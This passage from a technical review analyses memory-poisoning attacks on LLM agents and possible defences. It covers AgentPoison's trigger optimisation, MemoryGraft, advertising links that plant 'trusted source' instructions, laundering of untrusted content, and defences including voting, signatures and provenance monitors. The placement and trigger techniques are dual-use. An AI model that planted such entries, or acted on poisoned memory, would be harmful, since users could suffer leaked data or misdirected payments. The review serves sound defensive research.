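These results all come from experiments. There is less evidence from products in everyday use, and most of it comes from demonstrations by security researchers. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, showed that a prompt injection in outside content could cause lasting malicious behaviour through the long-term memory of an agent built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. Johann Rehberger demonstrated attacks on the memory of Google's Gemini the same year. Cisco reported a memory weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic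 has since fixed. Dash and colleagues list the Bedrock and Gemini work among "real-world incidents", but these demonstrations show that attacks on real products are possible without establishing that criminals use them.

Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to plant something in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real companies promoting themselves, including a security vendor. The companies were in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services.

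Most large assistants let a link fill in the user's message in advance. A company puts a button on its website that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the assistant with a message that asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The more aggressive versions included complete advertising copy. Website owners don't need to write these messages, because free tools generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

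These links use the channel of explicit instructions in a way that research on outside attackers mostly leaves out. Dash and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot write the user's messages, but here the request arrives as the user's own message. A defence that trusts the user and distrusts web pages would let it through. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a website may then trust comments left there by strangers.

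It is unknown how many of the attempts worked. Microsoft counted prompts in links, not assistants that had stored them, and reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The serious harms in its report are hypothetical, such as a business failing after its owner follows biased advice on cryptocurrency.

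## Why averaging and outlier rejection do not carry over to agent memory

In federated learning, robust aggregation rules such as Krum and the median limit the harm from false updates because all updates are vectors that estimate the same quantity, each counts for a known share of the result, most clients are honest, and engineers can test the finished model before they release it.

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents, puts memory poisoning in the same category as backdoors in a model's parameters. Both make the system misbehave later, on occasions that suit the attacker. But a defence has to address how the attack works, and an ordinary agent memory meets none of the conditions above.

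### Text has no mean

Sentences can't be averaged the way numbers can, even when the sentences are about numbers. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents in different organisations could learn from one another, and uses banks that verify customers' identity as an example. One bank's agent learns that three wrong one-time codes lock an account for 30 minutes. If another bank locked accounts after five wrong codes, the average of four would be wrong at both banks.

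Robust rules reduce many inputs to one, so they don't suit an agent's memory, which is useful because it keeps many entries. A system could average the vectors it uses to find entries, but the result wouldn't correspond to any sentence. Krum would return a real entry, because it picks one of its inputs. The office assistant described earlier had two entries about team dinners, one about expenses and one about trains. Krum would probably pick one of the dinner entries and discard the rest, including the expenses procedure.

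Yang, Kou and colleagues therefore have a language model combine memory entries from different agents. The model groups similar entries, removes duplicates, merges those that express the same pattern, and ranks the results by usefulness or by how many clients support them. They point out that this makes the machine that combines the entries "an agent in its own right".

That agent reads text from people it has no reason to trust. A median uses an update of −19 only as the lowest number in a list, but a language model may act on the content of a contribution, including claims about the other contributions. Suppose nine banks recommend comparing a company's legal representative with the public register, and a tenth writes that banks have agreed to skip this step for returning customers. The model might reject the tenth entry or add it to the rule as an exception. The outcome depends on the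 wording and the model, and no theorem limits how much one contribution can change the result.

Single-user agents have the same problem if their memory system uses a language model to extract and merge entries. MemoryDojo (Yang et al.) considers the possibility that later writes will put poison into new entries or into existing harmless ones. When updates are averaged, by contrast, a malicious update changes the result but leaves the honest updates unchanged.

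Text does help the defender in one way, because it's readable. A language model can recognise that an entry recommends sending customer data to an unknown server, whereas a list of a million parameter changes doesn't reveal what a backdoor will do. But the machine that merges the entries has to read each of them, so it can't use secure aggregation. As a result, the clients lose some privacy and the operator can see who contributed what.

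### Influence depends on retrieval

With updates clipped to a length of 3, one client in 1,000 can add at most 0.003 to a federated average, whatever it sends.

Now take a memory with 1,000 entries, one of them malicious, from which the agent retrieves five for each task. If $s(m, x)$ is the similarity between an entry $m$ and the task $x$, the malicious entry $e$ reaches the model whenever

$$\#\{m \in M : s(m,x) > s(e,x)\} < 5 ,$$

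that is, when fewer than five entries match the task better. The size of the store doesn't appear in this condition, because entries about other subjects don't compete. On the task that the attacker has in mind, the malicious entry fills one of the five places, and on most other tasks it has no effect at all. Its influence averaged over all tasks may be as small as the clipped client's, but the attacker cares about only one of them. Three such entries would make up 0.3% of the store and a majority of what the agent retrieves for that task.

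The entry's influence can exceed one fifth, because the model doesn't average the five texts. If four entries describe a restaurant's food and noise and the fifth gives an address for bookings, the agent will probably use that address because nothing contradicts it.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, designed an attack around this property. Their agents keep a store of past requests with solutions and retrieve the $K$ most similar ones as examples to follow. The attacker adds a few false examples and chooses a trigger $x_t$, a short phrase that has to appear in the victim's request. It has two objectives:

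$$\max\; \Pr_q\big[\mathrm{LLM}(q \oplus x_t,\; \mathcal{E}_K(q \oplus x_t)) = a_m\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \max\; \Pr_q\big[\mathrm{LLM}(q,\; \mathcal{E}_K(q)) = a_b\big] .$$

Here $q$ is an ordinary request, $q \oplus x_t$ is the same request with the trigger, and $\mathcal{E}_K$ gives the entries the agent retrieves from the poisoned store. The attacker wants the agent to take the harmful action $a_m$ when the trigger is present and the correct action $a_b$ when it isn't. For a self-driving car, $a_m$ might be a sudden stop.

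A federated backdoor has the same two aims, but the attacker has to change the model's parameters to achieve them. AgentPoison leaves the model alone and looks for a trigger that moves any request to an empty region of the vector space. If $E$ is the embedding model and $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the centres of the groups that the honest entries form, the search maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q \lVert E(q \oplus x_t) - c_n \rVert \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q \lVert E(q \oplus x_t) - \bar{E}(x_t) \rVert ,$$

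where $\bar{E}(x_t)$ is the average vector of all requests with the trigger and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term pushes these requests away from the honest entries, and the second keeps them close together. The search also requires that the trigger reads naturally and that the false examples lead the model to the harmful action. Because the false examples contain the trigger too, they lie in the same region. A request with the trigger then finds them and little else, however many honest entries the store holds elsewhere.

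Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with two language models and two types of embedding model. The table averages the results over these four combinations.

| Agent | Entries in the store | False examples | Share | All retrieved examples false | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
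| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 98.4% | 61.6% |

Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by only 0.74% on average. With a single false example in the store, the retrieval rate was still 62.0%.

The paper's summary reports an average attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. The 80% figure matches the retrieval rate, but the attack led to a harmful result in only 62.6% of cases. The poisoned share of the health agent's store was also above 0.1%. The rate of harmful results probably includes mistakes that the agents would have made without the attack. In one question-answering test, an older attack got its examples retrieved 1.2% of the time and never produced the intended action, yet 45.1% of results counted as harmful. The model in that test answered only 51.0% of questions correctly without any attack.

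The definition of retrieval success also implies that the health agent retrieved at most two examples, because two false ones could fill every place. An agent that retrieves more would also retrieve honest examples, and these weakened other attacks on memory.

The attacker in AgentPoison also needs a lot of access. It writes to the memory store directly, and somebody has to put the trigger into the victim's request. Torra and Bras-Amorós stress that this model of the attack assumes a known clean database, and the search for a trigger does use the centres of the honest entries. The search also uses the agent's embedding model, although the resulting triggers often worked with other embedding models.

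*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) poisons an agent's memory without using a trigger. It gave a data-analysis agent a memory of 110 entries, of which 100 described sound practice and 10 described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and recording it as passed. The attacker worded the unsafe entries as answers to common requests and tagged them "validated" and "safe". For each new request, the agent retrieved the three best matches by shared words and the three best by vector similarity, so an unsafe entry only had to reach the top three on one of the two lists.

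Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 entries, of which 23 (47.9%) were unsafe. If retrieval had been random, about four would have been unsafe. In federated learning, ten clients out of 110 would supply 9.1% of the average.

This test is small, and Srivastava and He wrote all the requests themselves. The agent built the whole store, including the 100 harmless entries, by running code in the attacker's document, so the unsafe entries were never tested in a memory that had grown through real use. The figures measure what the agent retrieved, not what it did next, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts. They do show how far an entry's share of retrievals can exceed its share of the store.

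### No contributors to count

Every robust rule that guarantees a good result assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ contributors are malicious. For a personal agent's memory, it's hard to say what $n$ is.

If a contributor is whoever writes the entries, an agent's memory has only one contributor, the agent itself, and it is honest. Memory poisoning doesn't require a second, malicious agent, although Torra and Bras-Amorós define it as the work of one. As in MemoryDojo, the agent itself can write the harmful entry after reading a page or an email from someone who never joined the system.

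The system could instead treat whoever wrote those pages and emails as the contributors, but anyone can publish as many pages as they like. This is the same problem as fake clients in federated learning, except that the attacker doesn't even have to register them. Often there is also only one source. If a single email says that a restaurant takes bookings through a new website, there are no honest, independent reports to outnumber it.

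Counting how many entries agree doesn't work either. An agent that obeys a malicious entry may store copies of it, so three entries can agree because two are copies of the third. Krum's proof assumes that honest updates are independent, but even an honest agent can write memory entries that depend on the attacker's.

### Honest entries are meant to differ

Honest federated updates differ because clients have different data, and aggregation rules treat that as a difficulty. In a memory, the differences are the content. Yang, Kou and colleagues suggest that an agent will benefit from a shared entry $z$ mainly if

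$$\max_y\, \mathrm{sim}(z, y) < \nu ,$$

where $y$ runs over the entries that the agent already has and $\nu$ is a threshold. In other words, the new entry should not resemble anything in the store. They call this a heuristic, because a familiar entry can still make an agent more reliable. An outlier filter applies the opposite test and rejects an entry for being unlike the others.

Similarity between vectors also depends more on an entry's subject than on whether it's true. "The restaurant takes bookings by phone" and "The restaurant takes bookings through its new website" would have similar vectors even if one were false, while an honest entry about expenses would be far from both. To be retrieved, a malicious entry has to resemble the tasks it targets, so it will usually lie close to honest entries on the same subject. This may explain why, in the MemPoison benchmark, a filter for unusual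 entries hardly reduced the success of single-entry attacks.

AgentPoison's false examples are easier to spot this way because they form a separate cluster. But an honest user's first few entries on a new subject would also form one.

When facts change, most of the entries in an agent's memory can be wrong. If an agent has stored three old recommendations for a restaurant and a new report that it has closed, the outlier is the entry it needs. A fraudulent change-of-address notice looks much the same, because it also contradicts older entries. A federated server has a similar problem when it can't tell a hospital with unusual patients from an attacker, but the result is a limited error in the parameters. An agent that chooses wrongly either misses the correction or acts on the fraud.

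FedWorld, a method from Yang, Kou and colleagues, keeps the differences instead of removing them. Its server collects evidence for and against each rule that agents have learned about their environments, then labels the rule as shared by all clients, specific to a group, private to one client, or unresolved. With enough evidence, the server could keep the banks' limits of three and five wrong codes and label both correctly. An attacker might still get a false rule accepted as a local rule, though the label would discourage other clients from adopting it.

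### Every version of the memory is in use

Theorems about robust aggregation concern the model at the end of training, which engineers can still reject before users see it. An agent's memory has no final version, and the agent may use each $M_t$ in its next session.

Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misstates the user's preferences and asks for outgoing invoices to be sent to a certain address. If an agent without memory obeys, it may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the request as a preference may leak every invoice from the next session on.

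A federated system releases one model to everybody, so an operator can test each version before release. Agents may also share one language model, but their behavior depends on the memory $M_t$ as well, which differs between users and changes after every session. The operator would therefore have to test far more versions. Testing the language model with an empty memory would not reveal the poisoning.

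Later honest contributions also do less to correct a poisoned agent memory. Honest clients in federated learning often repair the damage from a bad round, but a later session about train tickets doesn't change a poisoned entry about invoices. Averaging each contributor's messages over time helps against small biases in federated learning, but it requires many statements about the same quantity, and an agent may receive a supplier's new address only once.

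Poisoning an agent's memory is in some ways less harmful than poisoning a federated model. A poisoned entry in a personal memory harms one user, and only when a task retrieves the entry and the agent acts on it. A backdoor in a federated keyboard model would reach everyone who installs it.

### Where the federated assumptions partly return

These differences are sharpest for an agent that keeps its own memory for one user. Other designs lie closer to federated learning.

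| | One user's memory | Store shared by many users | Agents that exchange text | Experience trained into shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do contributions have an average? | No | No | Only numbers, such as success rates | Yes |
| Can the operator count contributors? | No | Yes, if it checks accounts | Yes | Yes |
| What limits one contributor's influence? | Competition in retrieval | Competition in retrieval | The language model's judgement | Clipping or a robust rule |
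| Is there a natural point for testing? | No | No | Yes, between rounds | Yes, before release |

In a shared store, the contributors are users with accounts, so it makes sense again to ask how many are malicious. In MINJA, one such contributor, an ordinary user, plants entries by asking questions. The memory in MemoryGraft also carries over between users and between sessions. Yang, Kou and colleagues list several systems in which agents share experience through a common store, and note that all of them assume the store is trusted.

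An operator can verify accounts and limit how many entries each user may add, much as a federated system can limit the number of examples per client. This again limits each user's share of the store, but not their influence. Suppose 1,000 users have 20 entries each, so one malicious user owns 0.1% of the store. If only two honest entries concern a certain patient and the agent retrieves five, the attacker can fill the other three places by writing entries about that patient.

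A question that hundreds of users have asked is harder to attack because many honest entries match it well. Federated learning also protects common inputs better than rare ones. But an attacker can word its entries to rank above the honest ones, so even a large majority of honest entries for that question protects less than it would in an average or a median.

*Federation over Text* comes closer to the federated procedure. In this system by Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Federation over Text*, agents work on different tasks in rounds:

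1. Each agent solves its own task with the help of a shared library of insights.
2. It reflects on its solution and sends the server a short text about the techniques that worked, without the task itself.
3. A language model on the server groups these texts with existing insights, looks for connections between them, and writes new, more general insights.
4. The server sends the updated library to all agents.

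On 23 everyday tasks, such as web research and office work, agents with the library succeeded 94.2% of the time, compared with 84.1% for agents working alone. On tasks that had not contributed to the library, merging the texts gave a 92.2% success rate, compared with 76.9% for pooling them without merging.

Such a system has clients, a server and rounds, and the server could test a new library before sending it out. But the clients' texts have no weights. Yao and colleagues let one text contribute to several insights because a technique from one field may be useful in another. A malicious text could also contribute to several. The library in this test came to about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so an agent can read all of it, and a harmful insight would not have to be selected by retrieval to reach the agent.

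A false insight would have to survive the merging, which reduced about 28,000 tokens of text to 2,000. False insights that seem to apply to many tasks are presumably the most likely to survive, and would also do the most harm. The method doesn't need labels, test cases or feedback from running a solution, which makes it easy to use but also means that nothing in the basic procedure checks whether an insight is true.

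Ranking insights by how many clients support them is the closest equivalent to a majority vote. It best protects insights that are already well known, but a new insight from a single client may be more useful. Yang, Kou and colleagues also describe a threshold under which a client shares a pattern only if enough of its own records show it. The threshold is meant to protect privacy, and only the client checks it, so a malicious client can ignore it. They leave protection against malicious contributions as an open question.

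When agents exchange numbers, a server can average them as in federated learning, but the average has the same weaknesses. For example, agents can report how often they called a tool and how often the call succeeded, so that the server can compute an overall success rate. If nine agents each report 9 successes in 10 calls, the rate is 90%. If a tenth agent falsely reports 910 failed calls, the rate falls to 8.1%. The median of the ten agents' separate rates would still be 90%, but the server can't compute it if secure aggregation limits it to the totals.

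Yang, Kou and colleagues propose another scheme, designed to limit such damage from the start. The server suggests several methods of judging an agent's work, and each client reports how well each method correlates with the client's own real outcomes. The server then adds up the correlations for each method and picks the method with the highest total. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so if the server rejects impossible values, one false report can change a total by at most 2.

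The federated assumptions apply most fully when agents turn their experience into training data. In some of the systems that Yang, Kou and colleagues review, each client fine-tunes an adapter on records of its agent's successful tasks, and the server averages the adapters. The contributions are vectors again, so the server can clip them, take a median or look for outliers. Tao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless adapter updates form separate patterns, which may also be true here, although they studied chat logs rather than agents' records. For memory held in a model's weights, which Torra and Bras-Amorós also cover, poisoning is not radically different from the federated problem.

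The remaining difference is that the clients' data now come partly from what their agents have read. A task can count as successful even if the agent followed a malicious instruction while doing it, and the client will then train on that record. Suppose an attacker has tampered with a popular web page that 60 of 100 agents consult. All 100 clients follow the procedure honestly, but those 60 may send updates that are wrong in the same direction. The median would then fall among the 60 bad updates, even though the attacker controls none of the clients.

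## Which defences can be adapted: validation, voting and signatures

Voting can work on text because it only requires checking whether answers match, whereas a median requires numbers. Federated learning already has a voting method with a security proof. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) train many models, each on a small random group of clients, and decide each prediction by a vote among the models.

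A malicious client can corrupt only the models whose group includes it. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious and each group has $g$ members, the share of groups with at least one malicious member is

$$1 - \binom{n-f}{g} \Big/ \binom{n}{g} .$$

With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, 18.4% of groups include at least one malicious client. At worst, all the models trained by those groups switch their vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 36.8 points (twice 18.4). Malicious clients therefore can't change a prediction that leads by more than about 37 points, such as 70% to 30%, whatever they send. Such a proven limit on an attacker's success is called a certificate. Cao, Jia and Gong report that their method classified 88% of handwritten digits correctly with a certificate against 20 malicious clients out of 1,000.

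There are too many possible groups of clients to train a model on each, so the method uses a sample of groups, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. It still takes many training runs, and each model learns from only a few clients. But the proof doesn't require honest updates to be similar or malicious ones to be unusual. If honest clients' data differ, the models' predictions differ more and fewer predictions get a certificate, though those certificates are still valid.

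### Voting over samples of memory

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, applies the same reasoning to an agent's memory. The random groups now consist of memory entries, and the vote takes place each time somebody asks a question:

1. The system retrieves the $m$ entries most similar to the question, which is more than the model needs.
2. It draws $k$ of them at random and has the model answer from those alone. It repeats this several times, each time with a fresh draw.
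3. A second language model, the judge, labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The system returns an answer with the most common label.

Suppose $t$ of the $m$ retrieved entries are poisoned. The chance that a draw contains at least one of them is

$$q = 1 - \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k} ,$$

which is the federated formula with entries in place of clients. Sharma assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned entry always makes the model give the attacker's answer. With five draws, that answer wins a majority only if at least three draws contain poison, and the probability of this is

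$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{5-i} .$$

For $m = 20$, $k = 5$ and one poisoned entry, $q$ is 5/20, or 0.25. The three terms of the sum are 0.088, 0.015 and 0.001, so the attack succeeds at most 10.4% of the time. The limit rises quickly with more poisoned entries.

| Poisoned entries among the 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws that contain poison | 25.0% | 44.7% | 60.1% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
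| Upper limit on attack success | 10.4% | 40.2% | 68.4% | 86.0% | 94.7% |

Ranking first among the 20 doesn't make a poisoned entry more likely to be drawn, because every retrieved entry has the same chance. But an attacker can easily write five entries, so the operator may have to retrieve more than 20. To keep the limit near 10%, the system must retrieve about 19 entries for each poisoned one. The formula gives a limit of 9.5% for five poisoned entries among 95, which contradicts Sharma's claim that with five or more the limit stays near 100% however many entries the system retrieves.

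Sharma tested the method on 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, such as what size of expense needs the finance chief's approval. A legitimate user had planted one false entry. Without a defence, the agent gave the false answer in 93% of cases. With 20 honest entries in the store, voting reduced this to 8.0% over 450 trials, below the limit of 10.4%. With only ten honest entries, the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time, again below the limit, which was 41.5%. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote the false entry itself, and voting reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. Each question took ten model calls instead of one.

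Voting on labels mattered because the attacker's answer is always much the same, while answers from clean draws vary in wording. In one run with 15 questions, counting identical texts let the attacker win 93.3% of the time, and counting labels on the same answers reduced this to 13.3%. (The 37.8% above is the more reliable estimate for the same setting.)

At this step, the proof wrongly assumes that the attacker needs three of the five votes. The system picks the most common of three labels, so two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones. If every such tie went to the attacker, the guaranteed limit for one poisoned entry would be 36.7%, the chance that at least two draws contain it. Requiring a true majority, and refusing to answer otherwise, would fix the proof.

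It is also unclear how the judge would work outside a test. Each test question came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one. If a judge could recognise malicious answers in real use, the system could discard them and would not need the vote.

The larger problem is that voting treats honest and poisoned entries alike. In federated voting, every group of clients learns the whole task, so a model from any clean group can answer, but a draw from memory can answer only if it includes the right entry. If one of 20 entries gives a restaurant's booking address, that entry also reaches a majority of draws at most 10.4% of the time, and the agent will usually have to say that it doesn't know. Sharma counts such an answer as a successful defence. Correct answers to ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but Sharma measured this with ten entries in the store. Even then, a fact held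 in a single entry would reach a majority of draws only half the time, so most of the correct answers presumably didn't depend on a single entry.

Voting over memory suits facts that many independent entries support. It helps least with facts that few entries support, such as a supplier's new address or a patient's only test result. The agent also has to vote before it acts, because it can't send several payments and then keep only one.

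### What a filter can't tell from the text

Sharma also claims that no filter can be certified if it judges entries only by their content when the agent retrieves them. The proof is based on the assumption that for any question and any level of similarity, there is a fluent text whose vector is at least that similar to the question's. The attacker picks such a text and adds a short false claim, which hardly changes the vector if the text is long. Sharma concludes that the filter will accept the altered text.

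The assumption ensures that the system retrieves the false entry, but a filter may use criteria other than similarity. It could reject every text that contains a web address, or simply reject every text. A filter that rejects every text would be useless, but it would let no false entry through, so the theorem is false as stated.

A filter that checks only an entry's text cannot accept every true entry and reject every false one, because an honest entry and an attacker's can have the same wording.

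The voting bound requires only a limit on the number of poisoned entries, not a record of each entry's origin, although Sharma infers that a certificate needs such a record. Records of origin make that limit easier to enforce, for instance by letting the system cap how many entries each user may write.

### Consensus among retrieved texts

A system can also compare what different memories imply. In *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agent reasons separately from several related memories and treats a memory as suspect if it leads to a different line of reasoning from the others.

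Sharma compared voting with a simplified version of this check. The agent answered once with its memory and once without, and if the two answers differed, it used the one without. The attack then succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% under voting. We can conclude little about A-MemGuard from this result, because A-MemGuard compares memories with one another. The simplified check also has an obvious drawback. A language model has no information about an invented company's policies except what is in its memory, so its answer without memory will differ from a true entry as well as from a false one. The attack may therefore succeed less often only because the agent ignores its memory.

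Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, take the geometric median directly from federated learning. Their system protects question answering from retrieved documents. It can't average the documents, so it measures how each one changes the internal state of a language model:

1. A separate model, the encoder, reads the question alone and then the question with each of the $k$ documents in turn. Each time, the system records the vector that the encoder has computed by the end of the text.
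2. The difference between a document's vector and the question's shows how that document shifts the encoder's state. The system keeps only the dimensions that respond strongly and shortens unusually long shifts.
3. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the common topic. What remains should reflect what each document claims.
4. It computes the geometric median of these remainders. It scores each document by its angle to that median and to its nearest neighbours.
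5. It passes the documents closest to the consensus to the model that answers, and never more than half of them, rounded up.

The median only helps to choose documents, so the answering model still reads them unaltered. In one example, the question was which group sang "Stairway to Heaven", and the two poisoned documents lay far from the other eight. Quan and colleagues report low attack success across three question sets and three families of language models, even when the attacker knew the procedure.

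Quan and colleagues prove that the selected documents contain no poison under two main conditions: fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned, and every poisoned document lies at a certain angle from every honest one. The second condition is close to assuming that the method works, and they acknowledge that it won't hold for every false document. They also assume that the attacker can't run the encoder. But they recommend choosing any openly available encoder, so an attacker could test documents on several likely candidates.

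This method suits public facts because many documents repeat them, whereas an agent's memory often has only one entry for each fact. If the agent retrieves five entries, the filter keeps at most three, even when nobody is attacking. If an attacker wrote three of the five, those entries form the consensus.

### Testing new entries on trusted tasks

FLTrust judged federated updates against a small clean dataset. An agent's owner can similarly test a new memory entry on tasks with known outcomes and keep it only if results improve. *Federated Agent Optimization* turns this idea into an acceptance gate for insights, rules and skills that other organisations have shared. Yang and colleagues have the receiving agent try the items one at a time, and it keeps an item only if its average score on the test tasks rises by at least $2e$, where

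$$e = \sqrt{\frac{(r+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\eta)}{2N}} .$$

Here $r$ is the number of items, $N$ is the number of test tasks and $\eta$ is the accepted risk of error. Scores run from 0 to 1. The term with $r$ appears because the agent either keeps or rejects each item, so testing could lead to any of $2^r$ agents, and the estimates for all of them have to be accurate at once. The factor of two in $2e$ allows for errors in both the before and after scores. If the test tasks are typical, then with probability $1-\eta$ the agent will be at least as good on average as it was without the shared items.

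The guarantee needs a lot of testing. With 10 items, 200 test tasks and a 5% risk, $e$ is 0.163, so an item must raise the average score by about 33 points. An agent that already succeeds on 70% of its tasks can improve by at most 30. Lowering the threshold to 5 points would take about 8,500 test tasks. Testing all 10 items as one batch lowers the threshold to 21 points, but a harmful item could then get in along with nine good ones.

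The gate rejects an entry that doesn't raise the score on the test tasks, but an attacker can get past it with an entry that combines real help with hidden harm. Suppose a shared procedure makes invoices much easier to process but also sends a copy of each month-end report to an outsider. If no test task involves a month-end report, the score reflects only the benefit. Even without a deliberate trigger, a random sample of 200 tasks has an 82% chance of missing a case that comes up once in a thousand. A federated backdoor likewise passes an accuracy test because the test data doesn't contain its trigger.

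Testing works best for procedures that apply to many tasks. A restaurant's phone number might help with one task in 200 and raise the average score by half a point, so it would fail the test even if it were correct. A personal agent that writes an entry after every session also has no trusted tasks on that entry's subject to test it with.

### What a signature proves

Another approach is to check where an entry came from. Torra and Bras-Amorós propose protecting long-term factual memory with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. To sign an entry, its author combines the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. In their example, a knowledge base holds rules from agents A, B and C, and each rule carries its author's signed hash. They note that this also works when an outside company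 hosts the memory, because the company can't change a signed rule unnoticed.

Suppose the office assistant signs everything it stores. It reads the stranger's email about the restaurant's new booking website, then writes and signs an entry containing the address. Three weeks later, the signature is still valid, which proves that the assistant wrote the entry and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the restaurant uses the website, and in this case the stranger's claim was false.

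Besides voting, the system Sharma tested attaches a tag to each memory entry, computed from the entry's text, session and time with a secret key on the server. When the agent reads its memory, it ignores entries without a valid tag. Attackers who wrote directly to the database succeeded 93% to 100% of the time when the system didn't use tags, and never when it did. AgentPoison assumes this kind of access. When a legitimate user planted the false entry, tags made no real difference, and the attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time. When the agent itself wrote the false entry after talking to the attacker, the entry got a valid tag and was among the entries retrieved in every trial.

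Sharma recommends replacing the signing key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all older entries. An operator who wants to keep those entries has to sign them again, including any that an attacker may have forged with a stolen key.

Torra and Bras-Amorós add a different protection for agents that consult outside knowledge bases they don't trust. The agent sends one random-looking request to each of two copies of a database, and the requests differ only in the item it wants. Combining the replies reveals that item, but neither server can tell which one it was, as long as the two don't communicate. This prevents a server from falsifying the answer to one chosen question. If both copies contain the same error, however, the agent still retrieves it.

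*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses records of who wrote each entry to give each agent a reputation score. Contradictory or suspicious entries lower the score, and an agent that falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. In one simulation, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then added false content. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, but probably crossed the threshold only after most of the harmful writes. Reputation helps even less with a personal agent, because the agent writes every entry itself and blocking it would stop the good entries too.

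### Authority that follows the source

A record of authorship would be more useful if it named the original source as well as the agent that wrote the entry, but the source is easy to lose. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses the term "laundering" for three ways untrusted content can come to look trustworthy. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, so the summary looks like its own note. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied. An attacker may also plant the same claim in several places, so the copies appear to confirm one another.

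Louck's defence labels each entry by the channel its content came through, such as the user's messages, a trusted tool or the open web. A monitor outside the language model assigns the label and never infers it from the text. The agent may act on entries from the user or a trusted tool, but it can use untrusted entries only to inform its answers. Anything derived from an untrusted entry stays untrusted, even after the agent rewrites it.

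Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the monitor checks the value that matters most for security, such as the recipient. If an untrusted entry led the agent to that value, the monitor allows the action only when two independent trusted sources support it or the user confirms it. The confirmation is valid once, for that exact recipient and amount. In the restaurant example, the assistant could tell the user about the new website but couldn't send the card number there without asking.

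This rule restores a list of contributors to count, which ordinary agent memory lacks. Only sources that the operator registered in advance can support an action, so web pages don't count, however many there are. Requiring two registered sources protects against one compromised source, much as a robust aggregation rule protects against a limited number of malicious clients. The sources must also be independent. When Louck let an attacker control two sources that belonged to the same organisation, a simple count allowed 67% of attacks, while a monitor that counted the two as one source stopped every attack.

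Louck tested five defences with eight language models. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action, in percent. Lineage is a record of which entries a new entry came from.

| Basis for the decision | Direct poisoning | After laundering |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84 | 68 |
| How trustworthy the text looks | 0 | 68 |
| Lineage that laundering can break | 0 | 47 |
| Checks within one session, with memory assumed clean | 84 | 68 |
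| Origin label that stays with the content | 0 | 0 |

Louck reports that the labels never blocked a legitimate action supported by trusted sources. A legitimate action based only on an untrusted source always needed the user's confirmation. In another test, the labels survived Mem0's rewriting of entries because the monitor kept its own record. Attacks in that test succeeded 50% of the time without the defence and in none of 96 trials with it.

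The zeros follow largely from the design, since the monitor received correct labels and the rule forbids the harmful actions. Louck also had a program check the rule in every reachable state of a small model with three memory entries and at most two sessions, but this model also assumes correct labels. Assigning the labels correctly is the harder part. For example, the advertising links that Microsoft found could give a company's claim the user's label.

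The monitor also has to identify which entry led the agent to a particular recipient. This is difficult when a language model combines several texts, and Louck acknowledges that an agent could reconstruct an address from harmless-looking fragments without the monitor detecting it. The rule also does not protect ordinary answers. If a false entry says that a medicine is safe, the agent may still repeat the claim, though it would show its source.

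### Signed records behind a shared workflow

When many agents share a memory, somebody usually has to process their contributions, so a signature on the original contribution doesn't cover the text that an agent finally reads. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) studies a server that turns records of completed tasks into workflows, which are reusable procedures with branches for different situations. It focuses mainly on an attacker who takes over the server and deletes, inserts, changes or reorders steps. Such changes reduced an agent's accuracy on maths, programming and fact-checking tasks by up to 73 points.

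Each contributing agent signs the record of its own task. The agents can't sign the workflow because they didn't write it, and a signature from a compromised server would be useless. An agent that wants to use a workflow downloads some of the records the workflow is based on and verifies their signatures. A language model then checks whether enough of the records support each step. To save time, the agent fetches records only for the branch it is about to follow.

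This check exposed about 80% of the altered workflows. The other 20% got through even though every signature was valid, because a language model judges whether a workflow matches the records, and it makes mistakes. The check also rejected between 8% and 23% of the genuine workflows, depending on the type of task. Ten records per step worked much better than one, and more than ten added little. A simple consensus check, which compared the results of several similar workflows, found only 21% to 52% of the altered ones.

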